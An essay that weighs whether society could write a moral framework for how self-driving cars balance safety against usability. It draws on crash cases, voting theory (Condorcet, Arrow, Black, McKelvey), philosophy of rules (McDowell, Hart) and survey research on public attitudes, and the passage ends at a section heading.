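# Can society write a moral framework for how self-driving cars trade safety against usability?

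## What the trade-off is and what a framework would have to do

In a self-driving car, the hardware and software called an automated driving system (ADS) do all of the driving while the system is on, and no human driver watches the road. Such cars already carry passengers in several American cities. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its cars had driven more than 200 million miles by August 2026.

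A self-driving car, like a human driver, constantly trades some safety for usability. Usability is how well the car serves as transport, which means making prompt, smooth and predictable trips without obstructing other people. A car that never left the garage would be very safe but useless, so someone has to decide how much delay and discomfort a given amount of safety is worth. A decision framework would settle this publicly through stated principles, standards or weights. Writers disagree about whether a society could produce one, and some doubt that it needs to.

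In *So, here's the problem with self-driving cars* (2020), an essay for the consultancy KPMG's magazine *Compact*, Frank van Praat, then a senior manager at the firm, described a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. A woman stands on the pavement beside it, talking on her phone. She doesn't look as if she is about to cross, but she might. The safest choice is to stop and give her a few seconds, but if she stays where she is, the car has held up its passengers and everyone behind it for nothing. Driving on is more convenient but may injure her. Van Praat writes that there is a "solid chance" of an accident if the car drives on. That seems too high, since most people who stand still with a phone keep standing still, but the trade-off exists even at a much smaller chance, as long as the car cannot rule out an accident.

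Van Praat also described a car that has to turn right onto a road with a limit of 80 km/h. It stops and scans for traffic, but a driver well over the limit may be just beyond the range of its sensors. On his account, the safest way to join the road is to accelerate to 80 km/h as quickly as possible, even though caution usually means going slower. The sudden acceleration is an uncomfortable surprise for the passenger, who cannot tell the reason for it.

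Something close to the crossing case has since happened in San Francisco. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist for the *Washington Post*, repeatedly stepped into a marked crosswalk to see whether Waymo's cars would stop for him. In one week more than a dozen did not, as Ionescu reported in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (2024). Waymo replied that its cars consider "signals of pedestrian intent" such as forward motion, and that a car might not stop if the cars next to it do not yield. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Fowler answered that California law always requires cars to stop for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Van Praat had doubted that an ADS would ever read a pedestrian as a driver does. Waymo's cars now attempt it, but they act on a guess about what a person intends, and somebody still has to choose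 how good that guess must be.

### How the car chooses a path, and where caution comes in

An ADS perceives, predicts and plans. Its cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, its lidar measures shapes and distances with laser pulses, and its radar tracks speed and works through rain and fog. It then predicts one or more likely paths for each nearby car, cyclist and pedestrian over the next few seconds. Finally, it produces possible paths for the car itself and picks one. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which large trained models do most of this, while separate software checks every path they propose against physical limits and traffic law and acts as a backstop if the path risks a collision. The cycle repeats a fraction of a second later, when the scene has changed.

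Hardly anything in this loop is certain. The planning software represents the woman with the phone as a position, a speed of zero and a range of possible paths, a few of which cross the car's path. How much weight the software gives those few paths depends on its settings, four of which have a large effect: the car's speed, its following distance, the gap it will accept at a junction, and the level of confidence required before it brakes.

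The trade-off is easiest to calculate for speed. A car travelling at speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the brakes engage and a deceleration *a*, needs *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. With a delay of half a second and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 9 metres at 30 km/h and about 21 metres at 50 km/h. Along fifty metres of parked cars, driving at the lower speed adds roughly two and a half seconds to the trip. In January 2026, a child stepped out from behind an SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, into the path of a Waymo car. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports the company's account that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, who had minor injuries. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so on those figures the car hit the child with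 less than an eighth of the energy it had before braking. A lower initial speed might have prevented the collision, but it would also have slowed every other trip past the school.

Following distance involves a similar trade-off. If cars keep two seconds apart, a lane carries at most 1,800 of them an hour; at three seconds it carries at most 1,200. Here most of the delay falls on the people behind, who had no say in the setting.

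In van Praat's example, a car waits at a junction to turn onto an 80 km/h road. The long-range radar on a test car that the taxi company Uber ran in 2018 reached up to 180 metres, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious crashes. An approaching car covers that distance in about eight seconds at 80 km/h and in a little over five at 120 km/h. If the turning car needs six seconds to get round and up to speed, it has enough time when the approaching driver keeps to the limit, but not when the driver is doing 120 km/h. Waiting does not help, because a speeding car could always be just out of range, so an ADS required to rule out that possibility would never turn.

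In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. One issue in the NTSB's investigation was how sure the ADS must be before it brakes hard. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software first labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and switched labels several times. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it never correctly predicted that she would cross. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking so that it could verify the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. At about 43 mph, the car travelled about 19 metres during that second.

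The one-second pause does not fully explain the crash. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road (she was looking at her phone), and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. But the pause was about as pure an exchange of safety for usability as one could find, and it was in one company's software.

In newer systems the trade-off is harder to locate. Waymo trains its driving models partly in simulation, using rewards and penalties. A companion program, the Critic, evaluates the driving for safety, legality, smooth turns and comfortable braking, so the balance between safety and comfort depends partly on how much each counts in training. Some rivals rely on a single "end-to-end" network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. A Waymo executive criticised this trend in Axios' *Waymo says there's no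 AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), and the company objects that outsiders can hardly tell how such a network reaches a decision. Waymo has a commercial interest in making this objection, but it matters for any framework that somebody would have to enforce.

Companies also adjust this trade-off after launch. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, quotes a Waymo manager, Chris Ludwick, on the effort to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that Waymo could not have expanded in San Francisco without the change. The cars will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would.

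### Cars that drive somewhere and cars that drive anywhere

How much a framework must cover depends on where the car goes. The engineering body SAE International defines the usual scale, from level 0 to level 5, in *J3016* (2021). At level 0, a human does all the driving. A level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a level 2 system handles both, while the human supervises. At level 3, an automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving in certain conditions, but a human must be ready to take over on request. A level 4 ADS needs no such human and brings the car to a safe stop by itself if something fails.

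A level 4 vehicle drives itself only in the places, at the speeds and under the conditions it was designed for, which engineers call its operational design domain. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. A level 5 car has no such limits and could go anywhere in its region of the world that a typically skilled human could reasonably drive, though it might still have to pull over and wait out a flood or a white-out snowstorm.

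If a junction on an 80 km/h road is too hard for a level 4 car, the developer can leave it off the map. This makes the car less usable, because it will not take passengers there. The developer of a level 5 car does not have this option. Van Praat's essay is about level 5, which he calls an illusion. He put the industry at level 2 when he wrote it; Waymo's service now runs at level 4.

Operating limits reduce the problem but don't remove it. Any city service will encounter cases like the woman with the phone many times a day. Unexpected situations also arise within the limits. SAE International gives the example of a level 4 car that stops for an object in its lane. A remote worker looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to drive over it.

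### Everyday risk and the trolley problem

Much of the public argument about the ethics of self-driving cars concerns the trolley problem rather than this trade-off. In this thought experiment from philosophy, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one other person. In the version for cars, a crash is unavoidable and an ADS chooses the victim. Basl and Behrends write in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that such questions have dominated both academic and public discussion.

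No crash is inevitable at the crossing. The car could ensure the woman's safety by stopping, but if it did the same for every person on every pavement, it would hardly get anywhere.

Johannes Himmelreich argued in *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* (2018) that these ordinary moments deserve the attention that trolley cases get. A philosopher working with engineers at Stanford University, he had expected to discuss whose life a car should save. Instead, they spent their meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk, which he had thought was easy. One reason he changed his mind is that answers philosophers worked out for desperate cases are of little help when nobody knows who will be affected or how badly. Another is that any solution sacrifices some safety or usability. Above walking pace, a car cannot be sure of stopping for a child who runs out at the last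 second, but walking pace is far too slow for people who need to get somewhere.

An ADS also applies the same driving habits in every car that runs it, so a small adjustment by a few engineers alters the risk and the delay for a whole city, whereas one driver who creeps up to crosswalks or rushes them changes little. Himmelreich writes that "algorithms become policy." Copying human drivers would not make the choice neutral. He cites research in Portland in which twice as many cars passed black pedestrians as white pedestrians before they could cross, and black pedestrians waited a third longer.

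Königs, in *Of Trolleys and Self-Driving Cars*, argues that self-driving cars are bound to crash, and that some crashes will leave only a choice of who dies. That is probably right, and somebody will have to decide what the software does then. But everyday settings come first, because they affect how often such crashes happen. A car that takes crosswalks slowly, for example, will seldom have one there.

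### Three tests for a framework

A framework has to guide real decisions. "Put safety first" fails to do this because it would keep the car at walking pace if read literally and permit almost anything if read loosely. Either engineers must be able to turn the framework into settings, or an inspector must be able to tell from a fleet's driving whether it complied. Checking the driving may be more practical for trained models, which may have no specific line of code for an inspector to examine.

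The framework also has to be acceptable to those who bear the risk. Passengers agree to the ride and gain from a quick trip. Vulnerable road users, meaning people outside a protective vehicle such as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, have the most to lose if the car's prediction is wrong, and they never agreed to the risk. Van Praat asks for decisions "acceptable for all humans", a standard few laws would meet. A lower standard, which speed limits roughly meet, would require only that the people at risk could accept how the decision was made, even if they would have decided otherwise.

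A framework also has to cope with new situations. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead while the lanes around it are clear. A rule about obstacles would let the car drive past the flames, when it ought to turn round or take another route. Nobody can list every case in advance, so a framework needs at least a sensible default for the cases it doesn't list.

These demands conflict. The rule "Stop whenever someone stands within a metre of the kerb" is precise enough to program, but it would strand the car at every busy bus stop. A principle broad enough to cover the burning vehicle gives an engineer little help in deciding how the car should behave at a bus stop.

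There are four main positions on this problem. Van Praat thinks that society as a whole would have to write the framework, and that this is almost impossible because values conflict and driving keeps presenting situations no one could have imagined. Others, including Himmelreich, hold that society must still agree on the answers, since engineers will otherwise keep making decisions in private that should be made publicly. A more modest view, reflected in British law and United Nations rules, is that an ADS need only meet the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The fourth position is that the trade-off should be quantified, with an explicit weight on each risk of injury and each second of delay.

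## The view that no such framework can be written

Van Praat gives two reasons for calling a framework written by society as a whole "almost impossible".

One reason van Praat gives is that values conflict. He wants the framework to come out of an extensive moral discussion and to produce decisions that all humans can accept. But people care about freedom, autonomy, equality, pleasure, safety and health, among other things, and no way of driving serves all of these at once. Stopping for the woman with the phone, for instance, delays everyone else. He believes that only democratic systems can resolve such conflicts, and that people will never get them to work at the scale required, which may be global.

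The other reason is that traffic produces events that have never happened before, and some of them probably "go beyond any human imagination". People can't write down the answer to a case they can't imagine, so the framework will never be complete.

Each reason makes the other harder to overcome, although van Praat doesn't make this point. A society with shared values could work out what they required in each new case, and one without them could still bargain over the cases one at a time, as legislators do with a tax code, if it knew them all in advance. Without shared values or a full list of cases, people have to argue again whenever a new case arises, but an ADS has to act within a fraction of a second.

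Van Praat also describes a trade-off between how well an algorithm predicts and how well anyone can explain its results. Weighing more variables tends to improve the algorithm's predictions but makes it harder to trace how it reached them. If nobody can explain the decisions of the car that drives best, citizens may have to choose between good driving and driving they can check against the framework they agreed on.

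Van Praat is not disappointed by this. He proposes "Hybrid Intelligence", meaning technology that extends human intellect instead of replacing it. The car would drive itself where trade-offs are demonstrably few, as on a highway, and would hand control to a human in good time where it expected many. In a footnote he mentions roads built for automated cars as another way to deal with the hard cases. He therefore rules out only level 5, although he put "they will never be built" in a heading.

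### Values without a common scale

Value pluralism is a more developed, philosophical version of the claim that values collide. It holds that there are several basic values, that they conflict, and that none of them reduces to another or to a master value such as happiness. Isaiah Berlin gave its best-known statement in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, arguing that people cannot have all good things together and that choosing between them involves real loss. A pluralist would expect disagreement about the crossing to persist however much information people had. Two people could agree on exactly how likely the woman is to step out and how long the queue behind the car is, and still disagree about whether the car should stop.

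Many pluralists add that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common unit. Joseph Raz described a test for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). To apply it to self-driving cars, suppose that one way of setting up a city's cars causes fewer injuries, another gets people to work sooner, and after careful thought neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal in value, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. But if the faster cars' trips became one second shorter, many people would still not know which to prefer. This suggests that the two options were never equal and cannot be measured on a single scale. A framework that works by adding up harms and benefits would then have no common unit for them.

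Incommensurability rules out a uniquely correct framework, but it leaves room for a reasonable one. If neither option is better, a society makes no mistake by choosing either, and it can choose by vote. Speed limits are set in roughly this way. Many towns have a limit of 50 km/h, although nobody has shown that it is the correct one. But officials can't tell the losing side that arithmetic settled the matter, so a lot depends on whether the procedure was fair. The pessimist can appeal to a famous theorem about such procedures.

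### A vote that goes in circles

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo have to choose between cautious, moderate and brisk driving for the self-driving cars in their town. Ada cares most about safety, so she wants as much caution as possible. Ben cares about comfort. He likes moderate driving best and can put up with brisk driving, but he hates the constant stops of a cautious car. Cleo wants to be able to predict what a car will do. A brisk car drives like the drivers she is used to, and a cautious car stops for everybody, but she can never tell whether a moderate car will stop, so she likes it least.

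| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | cautious | moderate | brisk |
| Ben | moderate | brisk | cautious |
| Cleo | brisk | cautious | moderate |

They vote on two options at a time. Cautious beats moderate with the votes of Ada and Cleo, moderate beats brisk with the votes of Ada and Ben, and brisk beats cautious with the votes of Ben and Cleo. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority's are circular, so every option loses to another. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this paradox in 1785.

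When majority preferences form a circle, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome. If the chair wants brisk driving, she can put cautious against moderate first. Cautious wins, then loses to brisk. If she had started with cautious against brisk, brisk would have won and then lost to moderate. Whichever option enters last wins, so the town's decision depends on the order of the votes.

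The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He considered every procedure that turns individual rankings into a group ranking, and asked which ones meet a few modest conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives them in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for any combination of rankings that people might have.
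- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others prefer.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two. Where they put brisk driving cannot affect whether cautious ranks above moderate.

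Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. This gives pessimists about frameworks better support than any complaint about parliaments or referendums, because better institutions would not help.

The same mathematics applies to value pluralism if values take the place of voters. Ada's ranking is based on safety alone, Ben's on comfort and Cleo's on predictability. If a single engineer cared about all three and preferred whichever option did better on most of them, her preferences would form the same circle. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to applying Arrow's theorem in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that a person might rank the options in any order, but a moral value allows only one ranking. The ranking by safety is fixed, so there is no reason to demand a procedure that would also work if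 it were different. Her objection stops the general theorem from applying to values, but the actual rankings can still form a circle. The engineer can better avoid the circle by no longer counting the values equally, for example by deciding that safety matters more than predictability.

### One scale of caution

A town choosing a framework can also escape Arrow's result, because the theorem depends on all five of its conditions. Starr and Kravitz (2009) point out in *Salvaging Majority Rule* that dropping any one of the conditions they list leaves a workable procedure. The most promising one to drop is unrestricted domain, since people's views about caution are unlikely to come in every possible combination.

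Suppose five residents have to decide only how fast a car should approach a crossing when someone is standing beside it. Their favourite speeds are 15, 20, 25, 30 and 40 km/h, and each resident likes other speeds less the further they are from that favourite in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, because a graph of them rises to one peak and then falls. The median, or middle, favourite is 25. If someone proposes a lower speed, the residents who favour 25, 30 and 40 vote against it, because it is further from what they want. If someone proposes a higher speed, the residents who favour 15, 20 and 25 vote against it for the same reason. So 25 km/h beats every other speed by at least three votes to two, even though it is only one resident's favourite. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, majority voting always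 produces a consistent ranking with the median voter's favourite at the top.

This result is also hard to manipulate. If the resident who favours 40 pretends to want 60, the median doesn't change. But for the same reason, the median doesn't reflect how much each person has at stake. Someone who crosses the road on foot every day with small children has the same single vote as someone who would like to get home half a minute sooner.

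Cleo caused the circle in the earlier example. On a scale from cautious to brisk, her preferences dip in the middle. Rearranging the scale doesn't help, and Morreau (2025) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the same is true of Condorcet's example, which has the same pattern. With single-peaked preferences, nobody ranks the middle option last, but here every option is somebody's last choice, so no arrangement can make everyone's preferences single-peaked. Cleo's ranking is still reasonable, because she is judging the cars by their predictability, which the scale of caution leaves out.

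### When caution has several dimensions

Cleo's case matters because real caution involves several settings, such as speed and following distance, which can vary separately and whose burdens fall on different people.

Suppose that a car can deal with an uncertain pedestrian by driving on, by approaching slowly, or by keeping its speed and stopping hard if she moves. The pedestrian prefers the hard stop, which is at least easy to read, then the slow approach, then driving on. The passenger prefers the slow approach, then driving on, and likes the hard stop least because it throws passengers against their seat belts. The driver behind prefers that the car drive on, then the hard stop, which is at least short, then the slow approach. A majority therefore prefers the hard stop to the slow approach, the slow approach to driving on, and driving on to the hard stop. The majority's preferences form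 a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent. The rankings differ because each person wants the burden to fall on someone else.

Such circles are normal when options differ on several dimensions. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that they generally include almost every option, so a series of majority votes can lead from almost any option to almost any other. In principle, a committee could start with a car that drives gently and considerately and end with one that drives recklessly, with a majority in favour of every step.

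Feld, Grofman and Miller replied to McKelvey and other "chaos" theorists that steering a series of votes towards the centre is much easier than steering it away, so plausible agendas will probably end somewhere central. A committee can also vote on one setting at a time. If members' preferences on speed don't depend on the following distance, and their preferences on each setting are single-peaked, every vote has a median winner. The committee then reaches a decision, although a majority may still prefer some other package of settings.

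Discussion may help too. In a Deliberative Poll, researchers survey a sample of citizens, bring them together to discuss an issue with briefing materials and experts, and survey them again. List, Luskin and colleagues (2012), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, compared preferences before and after such events and found that they had moved closer to being single-peaked. For this to happen, people had to come closer to agreeing on what the choice was about, but they did not have to agree on the best option. According to the version published in 2013, the effect was larger on issues that had attracted less public attention. Discussion may therefore help more with an obscure issue such as gap acceptance at junctions than with one raised by a fatal crash. It could also fail, as Cleo's example suggests, if some participants still thought the issue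 was safety and others thought it was predictability.

Another way around Arrow's impossibility result is to have people grade the options, since his procedures take in only rankings. Van Praat's wording suggests this approach, because he asks for "acceptable" decisions, and "acceptable" is a grade. If people grade each option as good, acceptable or bad, a town can order the options by their median grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged this possibility late in life. But people must mean roughly the same thing by "acceptable". If their thresholds differ widely, the grades carry no more information than rankings do, and a similar impossibility result applies.

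Arrow's theorem therefore supports the pessimistic view less than it first appears to. It shows that no procedure will produce a fair and consistent ranking for every society one could imagine, but a town needs far less than that to choose a tolerable setting for its cars. The objection that remains, mainly from McKelvey's work, is that when several settings are considered at once, the outcome depends partly on who frames the choice, and the losers will have some reason to object to that influence.

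### Judgment that no code captures

The best philosophical support for Van Praat's point about unimaginable events comes from McDowell's (1979) *Virtue and Reason*, which does not discuss cars. McDowell argued that no set of rules can capture a mature moral outlook. Following Aristotle, he held that the best generalisations about how to behave "hold only for the most part". However carefully someone wrote a code, she would meet cases in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong to her. This need not mean that she had changed her mind, because no formula could have fully expressed her view.

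According to McDowell, a good person sees which fact about a situation to act on, rather than following a code. Someone who skips a party to comfort a friend in trouble has noticed that the party would be fun, but the friend's trouble stands out as the reason to act. A ranking of concerns would explain why, but McDowell denied that anyone can write one in advance for every situation. If he is right, an instruction such as "safety first, then the law, then comfort" will eventually lead to a wrong decision. An ordinary driver doesn't consult such a list before crossing a solid line to give a wobbling cyclist more room.

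McDowell argues that even the clearest rule works only among people who already share a good deal, which goes further than saying that rules have exceptions. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add two, writes the series correctly up to 1000, and then continues with 1004, 1008, sincerely believing that he is doing the same thing as before. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fitted both our understanding of the rule and his own. On this view, the rest of us continue the series in the same way because we share a human sense of what is similar to what, not because of an inner mechanism. McDowell did not conclude from this that arithmetic is unreliable.

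That makes the problem worse for machines. "Slow down near people who might step out" works among human drivers because they broadly agree on what such people look like. An ADS may follow the rule correctly in a million cases and then, like the pupil, continue in a way no human would. The Uber car in Tempe came close to this when its software kept relabelling the woman in its path.

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied McDowell's claim to autonomous weapons in 2015. The blog post *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) sets out their argument, which has two premises: a machine can exercise moral judgment only if people can codify moral judgment, and people cannot codify it, so a machine cannot exercise it. The three hoped for an objection to autonomous weapons that would not also apply to driverless cars, but neither premise is specific to weapons.

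*Should we stop killer robots* includes two replies. The first is that a machine may not need written principles, because it can infer its own from many examples. This reply has become stronger since 2015, now that cars like Waymo's rely mostly on trained models. McDowell's account even lends it some support, since he thought that people acquire moral judgment from a few instances and some surrounding talk, without ever being given the full principle. But the reply doesn't show that a framework can be written. A model that learned excellent judgment from examples would drive well, yet society would still have no public statement of how the car trades safety for usability and could judge the driving only by its results.

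The other reply is that good moral judgment isn't all that matters. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser distinguish mistakes about the facts, moral mistakes, and practical mistakes such as reacting too late. Many human drivers have good moral judgment but still look at their phones while driving. The blog post imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgment that does so 5% of the time. It is hard to justify insisting on the soldier over the machine. The three philosophers answer that just-war theory requires combatants to act for the right reasons. Even if that answer holds in war, it doesn't apply to driving, because pedestrians need cars to stop and the reason matters little to them.

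The distinction is limited, however, because a machine that makes no moral judgments of its own still acts on someone else's. Uber's software made a factual mistake about the woman in Tempe. The one-second pause before braking looks like a practical mistake, but engineers made a moral judgment when they chose it.

### Vehicles in the park

Lawyers have long worked with rules that don't give a clear answer in every case. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car, and looking up "vehicle" in a dictionary won't settle the question. Hart called this feature of rules "open texture", meaning that general words have a core of clear cases and an edge where someone has to decide.

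Hart traced it to two human limits. Lawmakers don't know what the future will bring, and they haven't settled their aims for cases they never considered. Until a child turns up with an electric car, nobody has had to decide whether quiet in the park matters more than the child's pleasure. Hart's account thus connects van Praat's two reasons, since an unforeseen case often involves a conflict between values that no one has yet resolved. A rule that cars must stop for pedestrians using a crossing clearly covers someone halfway over, but it is unclear whether the rule covers the woman with the phone, who is standing next to the crossing and talking.

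Hart still thought that rules settle most cases, and that leaving some questions open until they arise is better than deciding them blindly in advance. He also described standards as an alternative to exact rules. An exact rule, such as a speed limit of 30 km/h, fixes the required conduct beforehand, while a standard, such as "due care", states what people should achieve and leaves its application to be decided case by case. On Hart's account, due care requires precautions that prevent substantial harm, but not precautions that sacrifice too much of other worthwhile interests, which resembles the trade-off between safety and usability in self-driving cars.

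McDowell's argument is mainly a problem for exact rules. His examples go wrong when a rule is applied mechanically, and nobody applies a standard that way. He was also writing about a person's whole conception of how to live, whereas a framework for driving has to cover only conduct on the road. So one can accept his argument and still write a standard for cars, with examples of how it applies.

A vague standard leaves somebody else to judge what it requires. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, consider a car that approaches a crosswalk at night and cannot tell whether an object ahead is a person. They conclude that the car should take precautions whenever vulnerable road users may be present, even if it is uncertain. Few people would object, but an engineer who has to choose a speed and a braking threshold must still decide how much precaution is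 enough. Human drivers face the same vagueness, but they learn what due care means from experience and sometimes from the courts. With an automated driving system, a company must turn the standard into driving behaviour before the car sets out.

Van Praat's remark that the framework will never be "complete" also covers two failings. A framework might give no answer in a new situation, or it might give a bad one. A default, such as slowing down and stopping where it is safe, easily prevents the lack of an answer. McDowell's argument concerns bad answers, because no default is right everywhere. A car that stops for every puzzling object, for example, may block a fire engine. How often that happens and how much harm it does are factual questions that philosophy cannot answer. Law has never been complete in either sense, and people revise it when it fails.

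### Acceptable to all humans

Much of the pessimism comes from how high the standard is. If "acceptable for all humans" means that everyone must actually accept each decision, any one person can veto it. Human driving would fail this test because it kills over a million people a year. Even List and colleagues, who are optimistic about what discussion can do, call unanimity "unrealistic".

Van Praat doesn't apply this standard consistently. He writes that democratic systems are the only way to resolve collisions of values, but democracies routinely make decisions that large minorities dislike. If the losing side need only accept the procedure, the framework has to come from a legitimate source and give some protection to those who bear the most risk, which is a difficult but familiar task.

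It is also doubtful that a framework must be global. Even a level 5 car only has to drive within its own region of the world. Carmakers already build for countries that drive on different sides of the road, and they could adjust a car's caution from country to country in the same way. Governments have also agreed on some common vehicle rules through the United Nations. Chen and colleagues also think it unlikely that a single universal ethical framework could be built into such cars, chiefly because a worldwide survey found that people's choices in imaginary unavoidable crashes vary between cultures. But they recommend governance that adapts and cooperates across borders. Unless every car must drive the same way everywhere, disagreement between countries is a reason to have several frameworks rather than none.

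### Handing the hard cases to people

Handing control to a human also has problems. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second. If a passenger needs ten seconds to put down a book, look up and take over, the car has to request the handover about 140 metres before the crossing, when the woman with the phone may not even have reached it. The car would therefore have to hand over whole areas rather than single hard moments, so that a human drove through the town and the ADS drove on the highway. That arrangement is coherent, but it rules out driverless taxis, which have nobody on board to take over.

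Companies have meanwhile put driverless taxis on city streets without waiting for a framework, and chose the settings themselves. This counts against van Praat's prediction about what engineers could build, at least for level 4, but not against his doubts about the framework.

Handing over the hard cases doesn't avoid the need for a framework either. Highway driving has its own trade-offs, such as how much distance to keep from the car in front. Van Praat would allow full automation only in situations with "proven limited trade-offs", and someone has to decide how limited those trade-offs must be. That means judging how much risk is worth accepting for how much convenience, which is the question he doubted society could answer.

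## The view that society must write it

Van Praat doubted that a society could agree on how its cars should drive. Other writers start from the fact that the cars are already on the road, which means somebody has decided how they drive, and ask who had the right to decide. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025), a paper from Széchenyi István University in Hungary, argues that nobody can turn moral preferences into a formal specification, but still concludes that society needs a "public, collective, principle-based normative framework". Its reason is that people have to know the principles a car acts on and be able to agree to them.

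### Risk without consent

Pedestrians never agreed to the risk from self-driving cars, and no company could ask everyone on the pavement for permission. *Generation and Governance of Ethical Risks in Autonomous Driving*, a paper in a Chinese journal, describes the result as a society forced to serve as a laboratory for the technology.

Pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, but the public did set the terms on which humans drive. Legislatures set the speed limits, the alcohol limit and the driving test, and courts decide what counts as careless. Those decisions stand in for the consent that no driver could collect. They still leave each driver a good deal of discretion over how gently to approach a crossing, partly because a driver's habits are much harder to regulate than a software setting would be.

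A fleet's setting matters much more than one driver's habit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that approaching a crossing slightly faster adds one chance in ten million of injuring somebody each time. A person who drives past ten crossings a day for fifty years would have about a 2% chance of ever hurting anyone as a result. A fleet of 3,000 taxis that each pass 300 crossings a day would injure about 33 more people every year.

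### What buyers would choose

If a city leaves the choice to the market, too few people may buy cautious cars, because much of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer. Imagine a town of 10,000 residents who each own a car. Cautious driving adds two minutes a day to each owner's travel. If every car drove cautiously, each resident would consider the safer streets worth five minutes a day, so everyone would gain. But an owner who switches alone loses two minutes and gets only a ten-thousandth of the benefit, worth about three hundredths of a second. She therefore keeps the faster setting, and so does everyone else. This is a social dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everybody worse off when everyone makes it.

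Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, found a similar pattern in attitudes to unavoidable crashes. Between June and November 2015 they ran six online surveys with a total of 1,928 US residents, who did small paid jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website and received 25 cents each for taking part. In the main scenarios, a car could save pedestrians only by killing its passenger.

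In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Asked for the most moral way to program such cars, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), they gave a median answer of 85. Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

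The answers changed when the researchers asked what people would buy. In the third survey, some participants imagined riding with a family member. On average they still rated the sacrifice as moral, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would make it was 19 out of 100, against 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

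Governments usually deal with a social dilemma by making everyone cooperate, as they do with compulsory vaccination. The last two surveys suggest that this would be unpopular. In the fifth survey, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, even when it would save ten lives. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that regulation might be necessary but might also lead to more deaths, if it put off enough buyers to delay the adoption of safer cars.

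Respondents were judging cars that nobody could yet buy, and the researchers warned that their opinions might change. The scenarios also left out uncertainty, which is what makes the decision at the crossing difficult. The results don't show that people would reject a rule requiring more caution. A car that slows down near pedestrians delays its passengers by a few seconds rather than sacrificing their lives, and it often makes them safer too. However, people would be tempted to choose a less cautious car on every trip, while few will ever face a fatal choice like those in the scenarios.

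Most people who ride in driverless cars today hail them instead of buying them. They cannot see how a car weighs a pedestrian's safety, but they notice which service arrives sooner, so companies face pressure to make their cars drive briskly.

### Owner, manufacturer or everyone

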